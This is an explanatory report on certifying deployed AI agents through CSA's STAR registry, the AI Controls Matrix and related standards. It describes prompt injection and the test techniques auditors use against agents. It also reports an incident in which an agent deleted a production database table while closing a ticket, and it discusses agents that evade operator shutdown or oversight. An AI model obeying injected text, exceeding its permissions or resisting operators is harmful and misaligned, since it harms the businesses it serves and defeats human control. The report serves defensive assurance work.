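# Security certification and public registries for deployed AI agents

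## How cloud services are certified, and why AI agents are harder to certify

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that plans steps and acts through tools, such as sending email, running code or issuing refunds. Customers increasingly ask the companies that sell or run agents to prove that the agents are secure. One form of proof is certification, in which an assessor examines a product or organisation against a named standard and formally states that it passes. Certification of agents is new, and it takes most of its vocabulary and many of its procedures from cloud computing, where businesses rent storage, computing power and finished software from providers whose premises they never see. Since 2011, the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a non-profit body, has run STAR (Security, Trust, Assurance and Risk), an assurance programme for cloud services with a registry that anyone can search.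 CSA extended the programme to AI services in October 2025.

### Why buyers rely on outside assessors

A business that stores customer records with a cloud provider is exposed to the provider's security weaknesses. It could assess the provider itself, but Leach (2024), in *Modern Day Vendor Security Compliance Begins with the STAR Registry*, estimated that a typical vendor assessment takes 40 to 60 hours of staff time, or $5,000 to $7,500. For an enterprise with 2,000 cloud providers, Leach put the total at roughly 100,000 person-hours and $12 million to $15 million a year, while each provider answers much the same questions for hundreds of clients. Leach is chief strategy officer of the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) and was arguing for its registry, and a real buyer would probably examine its critical suppliers closely and the rest lightly. Even so, the costs are large enough to explain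 why an independent assessor usually examines the provider once and many buyers read the result.

An auditor's report gives a customer's management useful information but does not relieve the customer of responsibility, according to the Journal of Accountancy. The amount of information depends on the kind of document, and four kinds are easy to confuse.

In a self-assessment, the provider describes its own security posture, which is the state of its controls, configuration and known weaknesses at a given time. A control is a specific safeguard that an organisation must have in place, such as a limit on who can read a database. The provider's staff fill in a questionnaire, and no outsider has to check their answers.

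An audit attestation is a signed report in which an independent auditor gives an opinion on whether stated controls exist and work. It can run to many pages, and the auditor may note failures while still giving a favourable opinion overall. A certificate is a much shorter document in which an assessor states that an organisation or product meets a named standard. The reader has to find out separately which parts of the business the assessor looked at.

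A registry entry lists one such document publicly. Listing involves no new examination of the provider, so the entry is only as reliable as that document. A vendor that advertises its STAR registry entry may have passed a third-party audit or may only have completed a self-assessment questionnaire.

### What ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2 establish

ISO/IEC 27001 is the international standard for managing an organisation's information security. A certificate covers a company's management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines it uses to find and deal with risks to its information. IEC (2022), which publishes the standard jointly with ISO, describes the requirements as generic, for organisations of any type or size, and does not let an organisation claim conformity if it leaves out anything in clauses 4 to 10. Those clauses require a company to assess its risks, choose how to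 treat them, check its own performance, report the results to top management and correct what went wrong.

An annex to the standard lists 93 controls, which ISO groups as organisational, people, physical and technological. A company compares its chosen safeguards with this list and must justify each omission, so two certified companies can have rather different defences. A buyer learns from the certificate that the company has a working routine for handling risk, but not whether a particular product would withstand a particular attack.

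Certification to the standard is voluntary. A company that wants it hires a certification body that an accreditation body has vetted, as ANSI's *ISO/IEC 27001:2022* outlines. The current edition dates from 2022. The period for switching from the 2013 edition ended on 31 October 2025, according to the certification body DQS.

AICPA, the American professional body for accountants, sets the rules for SOC 2 engagements, and accounting firms carry them out, according to AICPA & CIMA's *System and Organization Controls*. The provider's management first describes its system and the controls that protect it. The auditor then examines them against AICPA's criteria for security and, if the provider chooses to include them, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. The auditor gives an opinion on whether the description is fair and the controls are suitably designed, according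 to a summary by the audit firm RSM. A Type II report adds an opinion on whether the controls operated effectively, and lists the tests and their results.

A Type I report also covers a single date, while a Type II report covers a period, typically 6 to 12 months, according to *SOC 2 Reports* by PBMares, another accounting firm. Suppose a provider promises to close the account of every departing employee within a day. For a Type I report, the auditor reads the procedure and confirms that it is in place on the chosen date and would work. For a Type II report, the auditor takes a sample of the people who left during the period and checks when each account was closed, so only this report contains evidence that anyone followed the procedure. Type I reports are popular with start-ups that need to close a sale, because a provider can obtain one within weeks of writing its procedures.

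A SOC 2 audit produces an attestation report rather than a certificate, though vendors often describe themselves as "SOC 2 certified". Careful buyers check the report for exceptions, which are cases where the auditor found that a control did not work as described.

### The Cloud Controls Matrix and its questionnaire

The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) created the Cloud Controls Matrix (CCM), a list of security controls for cloud services, in 2010 because neither ISO/IEC 27001 nor SOC 2 is specific to the cloud. The current version, 4.1, appeared in January 2026 and has 207 controls in 17 domains, according to CSA's *Cloud Controls Matrix and CAIQ v4.1* (2026).

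The Cloud Security Alliance's *Introductory Guidance to CCM* (2026) lists domains including cryptography and key management (21 controls), data handling from creation to disposal (19), data centres (18), identity and access (15), logging and monitoring (14), staff vetting and training (13), threats and vulnerabilities (12), and change control (9). The matrix also maps each control to other standards, showing whether each standard covers it fully, partly or not at all, with suggested additions to fill any gaps. A company that already holds an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate can therefore work out how much it still has to do.

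A companion document, the Consensus Assessment Initiative Questionnaire (CAIQ), turns the controls into 283 questions, since a complicated control may need several. The provider answers each with yes, no or not applicable. In further columns, it can explain how it meets the control, who is responsible for it, and what the customer must do. These explanations are important because a buyer can't tell from a "yes" alone to a question about encryption what the provider encrypts or who holds the keys.

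*CSA STAR v4.1 Explained* (Somody, 2026) counts 11 new controls in version 4.1, including ones on securing programming interfaces, threat modelling and keeping a list of a service's components. New applicants must use this version from July 2027 and existing registrants from January 2028. Until then, a current listing may be based on the previous matrix, which had 197 controls.

### How the STAR levels combine them

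STAR for cloud has two levels. At Level 1, the provider submits a completed CAIQ, which CSA publishes. At Level 2, an outside assessor examines the provider against the CCM during a SOC 2 or ISO/IEC 27001 engagement, so one audit produces both results. Providers must complete Level 1 before Level 2.

| Route | What the provider obtains or submits | Who examines it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
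| Level 1, self-assessment | A completed CAIQ | No outside assessor; automated scoring is optional | One year |
| Level 2, STAR Attestation | A SOC 2 report that also covers the CCM | An accounting firm | One year, then a complete re-evaluation |
| Level 2, STAR Certification | An ISO/IEC 27001 certification that also covers the CCM | A certification body | Three years, with a surveillance audit each year |

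The periods come from the Cloud Security Alliance's *CSA STAR Certifications* (2023). A separate Level 2 route, C-STAR, combines the CCM with Chinese national standards for the Greater China market. On the SOC 2 route, A-LIGN's *What Is CSA STAR and Why Is It Valuable* explains that a provider's first STAR Attestation may rest on a Type I report, while later submissions must cover a review period of at least six months. A first-year attestation can therefore fail to show whether the controls worked for more than a single day.

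Level 1 is free apart from the provider's own time, and the quality of submissions has been uneven. THE Journal's *Cloud Security Auditing Tool Uses AI to Validate Providers' Security Assessments* (2025) reported that customers often had to interpret the answers themselves. CSA responded with Valid-AI-ted, an optional service that uses AI to score each domain of a questionnaire and awards a badge to questionnaires that pass. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Security, Trust, Assurance and Risk (STAR)* lists the price as $595 for up to ten attempts, and free for corporate members. The service improves the quality of the written answers, but it scores what the provider has written, so a thorough and plausible but false answer could still earn the badge.

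At Level 2, the important detail is the scope, which typically lists the services, departments and physical locations the assessor covered, then the exclusions. A provider with ten products may hold a valid certificate for only three, so Leach advises buyers to ask whether the certificate covers the services they will use.

The registry reached 1,000 entries in September 2020, by the Cloud Security Alliance's count. The Alliance's *Evaluate the Security of Your Cloud Service Provider* (2024) reports over 2,000 assessments by April 2024, and its *STAR Program for AI*, which predates the October 2025 launch of the AI programme, puts the figure above 3,400. These totals combine self-assessments with third-party audits, so they are a better measure of how many providers take part than of how much checking has been done.

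### Shared responsibility

Even a thorough audit of a cloud provider covers only part of what keeps a customer's data safe. Under what CSA calls the Shared Security Responsibility Model, the provider secures the cloud itself and the customer secures what it puts there.

The division of security duties between provider and customer depends on what the customer rents. A customer that rents bare computing infrastructure, which is little more than hardware and a network, must manage every change to the operating system and applications. On a rented platform, the provider also manages the operating system, while the customer remains responsible for configuring its own application. With finished software, such as a web-based accounting package, the provider handles almost all change management. Some duties change little between these models. The provider alone guards the data centre, and the customer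 decides which of its employees get access to what, using the provider's login and permission systems. For each model, the CCM shows whether the provider, the customer or both usually own each control.

This is why a breach can occur while the provider's certificate remains valid. If a customer leaves a folder of medical records open to the internet, the provider's controls may all have worked as described. But the model depends on both parties being able to tell who is responsible for what, which is harder with agents.

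### What a deployed agent consists of

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, defines an agent as a system that repeatedly plans how to make progress on a task, acts through the tools available, and observes the outcome. A chatbot that answers one question and stops does not meet this definition.

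An agent that handles refunds for an online shop, for example, is built around a large language model, which the shop most likely gets from another company. Software that Reid and colleagues call the harness turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back. It may also pause for human approval at set points. The shop supplies instructions in ordinary language, such as its refund policy and an upper limit on refunds. Tools let the agent look up an order, send an email or move money. Memory holds notes and documents that carry over from one step, or one customer, to the next. Credentials are the accounts and keys the agent uses to log in to the payment system and the order database.

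The agent may also be connected to other agents. Reid and colleagues define a link as any channel through which one agent can affect another, including a structured request, a message or a file that both can edit. Elaborate networks are still unusual. In consultations with industry in mid-2026, they mainly found internal assistants whose output people or programs can check, and customer-facing agents with narrow tasks and strict limits. They had not yet found organisations that deliberately linked agents across several business functions.

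Even the simple refund agent involves more parties than the two in the cloud model. One company trains the model, another may sell the finished agent, others run the tools, and the shop writes the refund policy and grants the agent access. If the agent issues a refund it shouldn't have, any of them may have contributed to the error.

### Where the cloud approach comes under strain

AI agents are already listed in the STAR registry as cloud services. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Listings for 201 Creations LLC* (2026) includes Ringle, an "AI employee" that answers calls and chats and turns them into orders, listed since 26 August 2026 with a CAIQ. That questionnaire covers matters any buyer should care about, including encryption, staff vetting and access rights. A buyer would also want to know whether a caller could talk the agent into placing a false order, but a questionnaire designed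 for cloud services in general is poorly suited to finding that out. Four features of agents explain most of the difficulty in certifying them.

An AI agent's behaviour varies from run to run. An auditor who confirms that a conventional system rejects expired passwords can reasonably expect it to do so tomorrow, because the same input produces the same result. An agent that refused an improper refund in the morning may grant it in the afternoon to a customer who phrases the request differently. Reid and colleagues distinguish capability, the ability to succeed under given conditions, from reliability, the ability to succeed consistently over repeated trials. They report that language models invent answers, lose track of long tasks and react to small changes in wording, and that these failings remain difficult to characterise scientifically. An assessor who confirms that a safeguard exists,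 or watches it work once, therefore learns much less about an agent than about conventional software.

Attackers can also reach an agent through ordinary text. To break into conventional software, an intruder usually needs a flaw in the code or a stolen password, and the owner can repair the flaw or change the password. A language model receives both its owner's instructions and the material it works on as text, and it cannot reliably separate the two. A sentence in an email, a web page or a support ticket can therefore act as a command. Hiding instructions in material an agent reads, to make it act against its owner's wishes, is called prompt injection. Version 4.1 of the CCM does a little to address this problem. Somody notes that a control on malware now also mentions "malicious instructions", a phrase broad enough to include prompt injection, although one control among 207 offers little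 protection.

An AI agent's bad output can cause a loss because the agent has the authority to act on it. In *AI agent closes ticket, drops a production table*, the security vendor Eve Security describes asking an agent to close a ticket in a tool for tracking software work. The agent deleted a table from a live database. The vendor has an interest in alarming its readers, but the mechanism is easy to follow. Access controls determine whether an account may perform an action, and the agent's account had permission. Everything a conventional audit would examine could therefore have been in order.

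Scale makes this worse. Reid and colleagues observe that agents work at machine speed, so a failure can spread before anyone intervenes. They also note that many copies of one agent share the same flaw, whereas human workers would make mistakes independently. The threat of dismissal, which helps keep employees honest, does not deter software. When an agent can start other agents, someone must also ensure that each new agent's permissions are no wider than its parent's.

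The parts of an agent also change often, so a certificate can become outdated. The model's developer releases a new version, the operator rewrites a paragraph of the instructions, an engineer connects another tool, and the memory fills up as the agent works. Cloud services change constantly too, and the CCM's change-control domain is meant to ensure that someone approves each change against an agreed baseline. That works well when engineers can predict what a change will affect. But a new model can alter the agent's response to almost any input even if every other component stays the same, and the company running the agent may not control when this happens. A three-year certificate with one audit visit a year could span many such changes.

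Cloud controls are still useful for agents. Reid and colleagues point out that organisations have long had to coordinate imperfect people, and that several of the methods they developed also work for agents, including minimal permissions, requiring one party to start a payment and another to approve it, audit trails, and checks on suppliers. An agent with a stolen key is as dangerous as a server with one. There is disagreement over how much an assessor must add to these controls, and three approaches have emerged. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* describes the first, which extends cloud controls and registries by adding a list of AI controls called the AICM and a route through ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing an organisation's development and use of AI. The second is AIUC-1, a certification standard from the Artificial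 Intelligence Underwriting Company, which tests the agent itself through simulated attacks every quarter and includes a yearly review of controls, according to the Cloud Security Alliance (2026). The third collects evidence from the system while it runs, including runtime attestation, which is signed technical evidence, often rooted in hardware, of what software and configuration is running.

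## STAR for AI: extending the cloud registry to AI services

A company that buys a customer-service agent often already has a procedure for approving cloud suppliers. Its staff look the supplier up in a registry, read a questionnaire or an audit report, and ask about anything missing. STAR for AI extends this procedure to AI, with the same registry, the same two levels and the same kinds of auditor. The Cloud Security Alliance offers it to any organisation that builds or deploys AI, or embeds AI in a service it sells.

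### The case for building on cloud assurance

The main argument for extending STAR to AI services is practical. Purchasing departments, auditors and regulators take few of the many security frameworks seriously, and Security Boulevard's *Frameworks Don’t Build Trust. Adoption Does* (2026) counts STAR among the exceptions. STAR spares suppliers repeated questionnaires and lets buyers compare companies that have answered the same questions. Security Boulevard adds that it became more useful as regulation tightened, because regulators accepted a listing as evidence of systematic governance. A new scheme for agents would have to earn that acceptance from scratch.

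There is also a technical argument: most of an agent is ordinary software. A thief who steals the refund agent's key to the payment system can issue refunds without deceiving the model. Any serious assessment of the agent therefore has to include encryption, access rights, logging and staff vetting, all of which the Cloud Controls Matrix (CCM) covers. Bregkou (2026), in *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*, concludes that a company that follows the CCM can extend its existing work to AI. Bregkou is an analyst at CSA and so has an interest in this conclusion, but the point about shared infrastructure holds regardless.

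### How the AI Controls Matrix is built

The AI Controls Matrix (AICM) is the list of controls used in every STAR for AI assessment. CSA released it in 2025 with 243 controls and updated it in mid-2026. Version 1.1 has 247 controls in 18 domains. Seventeen domains come from the CCM, one of them renamed. Bregkou describes the AICM as a superset of CCM version 4.1, which has 207 controls, so about 40 of the AICM's controls are additions.

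The one new domain, Model Security, has 13 controls that deal with threats to the model itself. An attacker might tamper with the training data to make the model misbehave, or steal the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it responds. The remaining 27 or so new controls are in domains that the AICM shares with the CCM. The audit firm Coalfire found a similar balance in the first version, with 37 controls specific to AI, 183 that apply to both AI and cloud services, and 22 for cloud services alone.

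Model Security is probably not the most important domain for a company that deploys agents, because most of these companies rent a model from a developer and can do little to protect its weights. They do control the software around the model, including the tools it can call and the text it receives. The controls for that software are mostly in an older domain, application and interface security.

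Several companies usually contribute to one AI service, so the AICM divides responsibility among them. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* lists five roles. A model provider develops and trains the model. A cloud service provider supplies the infrastructure on which it runs. An orchestrated service provider supplies the layer that connects models to tools and data. An application provider builds the finished product, and an AI customer uses it. A shop that uses a refund agent is an AI customer, and if it built the agent itself, it is also an application provider.

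Auditors can check the same control differently for different roles. For example, one control requires a plan for fixing problems found in audits. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) tells the auditor of an application provider to trace each finding to a plan with an owner and a completion date, and to confirm that someone verified the fix after release. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* tells the auditor of an AI customer to check whether the customer makes its vendors prove that they have resolved problems, and to look for a record of who accepted the risk when a fix was postponed.

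This division solves part of the problem that agents create for the cloud's shared responsibility model, because it includes parties that a split between provider and customer leaves out. It does not settle which party is at fault when an agent issues an improper refund.

### Three controls that matter for agents

Three controls in the application and interface security (AIS) domain deal directly with what an agent can do and how an attacker might misdirect it.

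The full text of AIS-11 is "Establish security boundaries for agents." The auditing guidelines supply almost all of its practical meaning. The auditor first asks for a list of the agent's roles, the programming interfaces it can call and the actions it may take, and checks that someone has approved it. The auditor then verifies that technical measures, such as a filter between the agent and the systems it calls, enforce those limits. Next, the auditor reads the logs for unauthorised actions, unapproved tool calls and changes in behaviour, and confirms that violations were investigated. For sensitive tasks, the auditor also considers whether a person can override the agent or must confirm each step.

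Suppose an agent may issue refunds of up to $100. An instruction telling the model not to exceed that limit would be weak evidence of a boundary. A payment system that rejects larger refunds from the agent's account would be much stronger evidence, because it works even if someone persuades the model to exceed the limit. The guidelines ask for this second kind of enforcement, which is one of the areas where cloud auditors' experience applies well.

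AIS-13 requires an agent's tools and plugins to run in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep a compromised tool from reaching critical systems or data. Its auditing guidelines are much longer. The auditor obtains an inventory of every tool and plugin, then compares it with product documentation, plugin directories and architecture diagrams to find anything the provider left out. After sorting the tools by risk, the auditor picks a sample and inspects how each one is isolated, what files and networks it can reach, and how much computing power it can use. The auditor also reads reports from penetration tests, in which specialists tried to break out of the sandbox.

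AIS-15, which addresses prompt injection, calls for mechanisms that let the model "clearly distinguish user-provided input instructions from data and system instructions". The auditor interviews the engineers and lists every feature that passes a user's text to a model. For a sample of these features, the auditor checks that the software marks off the user's text, stores the provider's own instructions separately, and combines the two only on the provider's servers.

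The auditor is then supposed to attack the application and observe whether the model keeps to its original instructions. The guidelines suggest inserting characters that separate one kind of text from another, placing text that looks like an instruction in a field meant for data, and changing the text's encoding to get past filters. The first approach to certifying agents therefore includes some testing of the agent itself, at least in its guidance.

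How much this testing reveals depends on the auditor. The guidelines for AIS-15 do not set a minimum number of attacks or a maximum failure rate, and CSA tells auditors to use professional judgment and adapt the procedures. Since a later attack may succeed where earlier ones failed, ten failed attacks are far weaker evidence of safety than ten thousand. Most of the steps also concern text typed by a user. An agent that reads email is exposed to anyone who can send it a message, and only the test that places instructions in data fields resembles this.

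More fundamentally, current models cannot fully provide what AIS-15 requires. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a website runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by making the database treat the user's text strictly as data, but language models have no equivalent safeguard. Developers can train a model to prioritize its owner's instructions or mark which text is data, but the NCSC thinks it very possible that no one will ever completely eliminate prompt injection.

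A truthful "yes" to AIS-15 therefore means the provider has made prompt injection harder. AIS-11 and AIS-13 arguably matter more to a buyer because they limit the damage when an injection succeeds.

Two other controls, AIS-09 and AIS-10, require providers to screen the model's inputs and outputs. For both, the auditor confirms that the provider red-teams its systems, with testers attacking them as an adversary would, and acts on the findings. The guidelines specify that this be done "periodically" and "regularly" but set no interval.

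The AICM also partly accounts for how often agents change. Under change-control item CCC-02, the auditor samples recent releases, which may include rewritten prompts, new models or new features, and checks that the provider tested and approved each change beforehand and could reverse it afterwards. A separate control requires new or updated independent assessments after significant changes. These rules would catch a provider that swaps models without testing, but they depend on the provider to recognise that a change is significant.

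### The questionnaire and its automated scoring

At Level 1, a provider fills in the AI-CAIQ, the questionnaire that accompanies the AICM, and CSA publishes the answers. Version 1.1 has 320 questions, compared with 283 in the cloud questionnaire. Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026) gives "Are audit policies reviewed annually?" as an example. The provider answers yes or no and can justify the answer and point to evidence. For AIS-15, the provider states whether the product has mechanisms to separate instructions from data and explains what they are.

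Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2* (2025) allows providers to answer "yes" when a control has minor gaps, if they document the gaps, a plan to close them and a target date. CSA reasons that demanding perfection at once would discourage gradual improvement. The rule is sensible for a young field, but it makes a count of "yes" answers nearly useless for comparing two agents, so buyers have to read the providers' explanations.

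A provider can also submit the questionnaire to Valid-AI-ted, the automated scoring service that CSA first offered for cloud questionnaires. Its language model scores the answers and comments on gaps and areas for improvement. According to the Cloud Security Alliance (2025), the Valid-AI-ted badge shows that a self-assessment meets its benchmarks for "completeness, clarity, and governance maturity". The benchmarks come from the AICM's implementation and auditing guidelines.

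A provider may learn from the comments about a control it has never considered, but it can also use them to improve its written answer without changing the product. When the cloud version of the service launched, CSA gave its corporate members unlimited submissions, according to THE Journal. It also let makers of compliance software license the scoring criteria and build them into their own products. A company could then draft its answers with software designed around the criteria used to score them.

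### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

ISO/IEC 42001 was the basis of the first Level 2. Linford & Co's *CSA STAR for AI & ISO/IEC 42001* classifies it as a management system standard, and the AICM as a framework of AI security controls. The standard has the same structure as ISO/IEC 27001 and applies the same cycle of assessing risks, treating them and checking the results to a company's AI activities.

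The main addition is an impact assessment, which requires the company to consider how its AI systems could affect individuals, groups and society, as well as how they could harm the company. An annex lists 38 controls on subjects such as the quality and origin of data, the stages of an AI system's life, information for users, and relations with suppliers. As with ISO/IEC 27001, a company can leave out controls if it justifies the omission.

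*Microsoft leads the way earning CSA STAR for AI 42001* (Vaiti, 2025) reports that, for its certification, Microsoft compared every control in the annex with its existing practices for Microsoft 365 Copilot, its AI assistant for office software. Microsoft then published a document that lists each requirement and how the company meets it.

An auditor working to ISO/IEC 42001 would expect the shop to have considered what happens to customers whose refunds are wrongly refused, made someone responsible for the refund agent, and kept records of how it evaluated the agent and dealt with complaints. The standard does not set a test that the agent must pass, such as resisting a forged refund request. According to Bregkou, ISO/IEC 42001 defines requirements and broad objectives, and the AICM specifies how to put them into practice.

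### How Level 2 changed in its first year

When Level 2 opened on 20 November 2025, a company needed an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from an accredited certification body, a completed AI-CAIQ, and a passing score from Valid-AI-ted. Only the certificate involved an outside auditor, who examined the company's management system against ISO/IEC 42001. The company wrote its own AI-CAIQ answers about the AICM's controls, and Valid-AI-ted used a language model to score them. A company could therefore reach Level 2 without any human assessor comparing those answers with the product.

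CSA was fairly open about this, calling the scheme an initial version that would meet an immediate need while the industry learned more about AI risks and developed new ways to assess them. It was less careful in its press release, which described the result as a certification and quoted an executive at one of the first holders who called it "independently validated assurance". The assurance was independently validated for the management system but not for the individual AI controls.

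The rules became stricter in March 2026, when the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) published *Requirements for Bodies Providing STAR for AI Certification* (2026), which sets out how a certification body must assess the AICM as part of an ISO/IEC 27001, ISO/IEC 42001 or combined audit. CSA's *Guidelines for CPAs Providing CSA STAR or STAR for AI Attestation Program* (2026), published the same day, lets accounting firms add the AICM to a SOC 2 engagement. Under CSA's *Submission Guide* (2026), released in October, the auditor who carried out a certification audit must submit the result to the registry. In the original scheme, the company submitted its own documents.

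By late 2026 there were four routes to Level 2.

| Route | What the outside assessor examines | Who carries out the assessment |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001 | The information security management system and the AICM | A certification body |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The AI management system and the AICM | A certification body |
| ISO/IEC 27001 and 42001 | Both management systems and the AICM | A certification body |
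| SOC 2 | The controls in the SOC 2 report and the AICM | An accounting firm |

Every route also requires an AI-CAIQ that has gone through Valid-AI-ted, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Security, Trust, Assurance & Risk (STAR) Program*.

The new routes make Level 2 more demanding because an outside assessor now has to look at the AI controls, which is a large improvement. They also make it easier to reach, because a company can use its existing ISO/IEC 27001 certification or SOC 2 audit without setting up the AI management system that was originally compulsory. For a buyer concerned mainly with security, that is probably a good trade, since the AICM covers an agent's tools and boundaries in far more detail than ISO/IEC 42001 does. A buyer who also cares about unfair or harmful decisions has reason to prefer a route that includes ISO/IEC 42001.

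### Reading a registry entry for an agent

Sierra sells a platform that businesses use to run customer-service agents. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Conversational AI* (2025) is a short entry for that platform.

The entry's first lines give the product's name, a one-sentence description ("the conversational AI platform for businesses") and the date of listing, April 2025. They do not identify the model Sierra's agents use, the tools they can call or the actions they can take, so a buyer learns very little about what an assessment of the product would need to cover.

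Under Level 1, Sierra's entry has a cloud questionnaire, version 4.0.3, dated 3 April 2025. By mid-2026 the registry had marked it "Deprecated" because Sierra had not updated it for more than a year. CSA says the label does not necessarily mean the company fails to comply, and suggests asking for a new version. The answers may still be accurate, but they describe the service as it was in April 2025. Like Ringle's answers, they cover cloud services in general rather than agents.

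The next heading, "STAR Level 2", carries the words "Third-Party Audit" and is followed by an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate dated 21 October 2025. The entry has no AI-CAIQ, which every version of STAR for AI Level 2 has required, so the heading does not mean that Sierra's product has reached that level. The certificate shows that an auditor approved Sierra's system for managing AI. The entry doesn't give the certificate's scope, so a buyer would need to see the certificate itself to find out which of Sierra's activities the auditor examined.

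CSA seems to have noticed that this could be confusing. A more recent registry page lists a certificate of the same kind under "Partner Entries", separate from the STAR levels. Cloud Security Alliance's *Listings for Sierra Technologies, Inc* (2025) still showed only a cloud questionnaire and the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in late November 2026.

Sierra has also announced that it holds an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, but its registry entry does not list it. An entry shows what a provider has chosen to submit, so if a document is missing, it may not exist or the provider may not have uploaded it.

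The Cloud Security Alliance's entries for other products show how much listings can differ. *STAR Registry Listing for Reachly Agentic OS* (2026) covers a platform whose main deployment takes orders for fast-food restaurants. *STAR Registry Listing for ClawSecure Security Platform* (2026) covers a service that scans other companies' agents for security problems. *STAR Registry Listing for Zendesk* (2014) has grown since the customer-service software company joined that year, and now includes Level 2 of STAR for AI.

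| Listing | AI questionnaire | Automated score | AI-related certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra | None | None | ISO/IEC 42001, October 2025 |
| Reachly | Version 1.0.2, April 2026 | Passed | None |
| ClawSecure | Version 1.0.2, March 2026 | None | None |
| Zendesk | Version 1.0.2, November 2025 | Passed | ISO/IEC 42001, October 2025 |

A buyer comparing Sierra with Reachly would find different kinds of evidence. An outside auditor has examined how Sierra manages AI, but Sierra has not published answers about individual AI controls. Reachly has published those answers, but its entry shows no outside audit. Its description mentions defences against prompt injection and a way to hand difficult cases to a person. Neither listing includes results from attacks on the agent. Since June 2026, companies certified under AIUC-1 have been able to add its trustmark to their listings (Cloud Security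 Alliance, 2026), which may fill that gap for some products.

Even Zendesk's fuller entry needs careful reading. Its Level 2 line consists of a scored AI-CAIQ and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, the combination CSA accepted in November 2025. An entry under the March 2026 rules would carry the same label, but an assessor would have examined the AI controls directly. Zendesk's AI questionnaire was also a year old in November 2026 and uses the previous version. By then some providers had moved to version 1.1, including the AI governance company Trustethica (Cloud Security Alliance, *STAR Registry Listing for Trustethica*, 2026).

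### Who has joined

Anthropic, Sierra and Zendesk had posted ISO/IEC 42001 certificates in the registry by the time the programme launched, according to the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA, 2025). Microsoft and Zendesk became the first two holders of Level 2 on the day it opened. Microsoft's Level 2 status covers Microsoft 365, and it published its cloud and AI questionnaires. Level 2 grew slowly at first. BriefGlance's *Andesite AI Secures Cloud Security Alliance AI-STAR Level 2 Certification* described Andesite AI as only the third company to reach it, at the end of January 2026. The registry's total of more than 3,400 assessments is a poor measure of growth since STAR for AI began, because CSA was already using that figure before then.

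Security Boulevard found that the early participants were mostly large cloud companies, AI platforms and established software firms, which already had compliance staff. Companies that sell security products for agents were largely absent. It saw their absence as a threat to the programme's legitimacy, because they were asking customers to trust controls that they had not documented for themselves. ClawSecure had joined two months earlier, however, and Trustethica, which monitors AI systems while they run, followed in August. Two small vendors do not refute the criticism, but their participation suggests that the cost of Level 1 is not what keeps the others away.

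### What publication adds to a self-assessment

A Level 1 self-assessment is only the provider's own claim, and the provider has an incentive to describe its defences generously. The Cloud Security Alliance has defended the registry by citing transparency and competition. In 2020 its chief technology officer, Daniele Catteddu, said the original goal was to encourage providers to make security a "market differentiator".

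Publication could also discourage false answers. A false answer given privately to one customer may never be discovered. If the provider publishes it under its own name, every customer, competitor and former employee can read it, and the provider could lose much more than one contract if the answer is exposed. This is a reasonable argument for preferring a public questionnaire to a private one, even when neither has been audited.

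Publishing providers' answers is weakest as a check on the questions most specific to agents, because those answers are the hardest to prove false. A customer can check a provider's claim that it encrypts all stored data with keys only the customer holds, but it is hard to disprove a claim that an agent has mechanisms to separate instructions from data. A researcher who tricks the agent has shown that the mechanisms failed, but the provider never promised that they would always succeed, and CSA's rules allow for minor gaps.

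It also has no effect on a provider that does not answer. Sierra could keep a listing for more than a year without completing the AI questionnaire, and a provider of an "AI employee" such as Ringle can join with the cloud questionnaire alone. The registry still makes the omission visible, so a buyer can, with almost no effort, ask a supplier for its AI-CAIQ, or for the reason it has none.

### The Catastrophic Risk Annex

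CSA is also extending the AICM to much more serious failures. In April 2026, Cloud Security Alliance's *CSAI Foundation Announces Key Milestones to Secure the Agentic Control Plane* introduced a Catastrophic Risk Annex, which will add controls for the loss of human oversight, uncontrolled behaviour by AI systems, and other large-scale, irreversible harm to society. The CSAI Foundation, a non-profit that CSA set up to work on AI security and safety, runs the project. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation that supports AI safety work, funds it.

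Project staff will start by identifying the existing AICM controls that bear on catastrophic risk. They will then write new controls where they find gaps and specify what evidence an independent assessor should collect, according to Campus Technology's *Cloud Security Alliance Expands Focus on Governance and Assurance for Agentic AI* (2026). A group of experts in AI safety, cybersecurity and national security is drafting and reviewing the controls.

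The original plan had four phases between June 2026 and December 2027. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Catastrophic Risk Annex* scheduled the first for June to September 2026, when the project would turn catastrophic scenarios into controls that an auditor can check. Security Boulevard expected these controls to cover limits on autonomy, tool management and system containment. The second phase would develop tests of whether the controls withstand attacks, such as attempts to expand an agent's permissions or prevent operators from reversing its actions. In the third phase, AI laboratories, cloud providers and other companies would take part in pilot assessments. The final phase would produce registry entries and an industry-wide report on the state of such controls.

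Later descriptions give a less ambitious schedule. In August 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) described three phases, ending with pilot audits, and did not mention registry entries. Its *Catastrophic Risk Annex* now allows all of 2026 and 2027 for drafting, with pilot audits in 2027 and completion still due in December 2027. The drafting may be taking longer than CSA first expected.

The Annex matters for ordinary agents as well as for extreme scenarios. Security Boulevard argues that the existing AICM does not yet fully address autonomous behaviour, uncontrolled escalation or the loss of human oversight, and that companies deploying agents already face these problems. A small example would be an agent that keeps issuing refunds after its operator has tried to stop it. AIS-11 covers whether a person can override an agent in sensitive tasks, but the second phase of the original plan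 would test whether such controls still work when an agent or an attacker tries to get around them. Buyers are unlikely to see registry entries based on such tests before the end of 2027.

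## AIUC-1: certifying an agent by testing it

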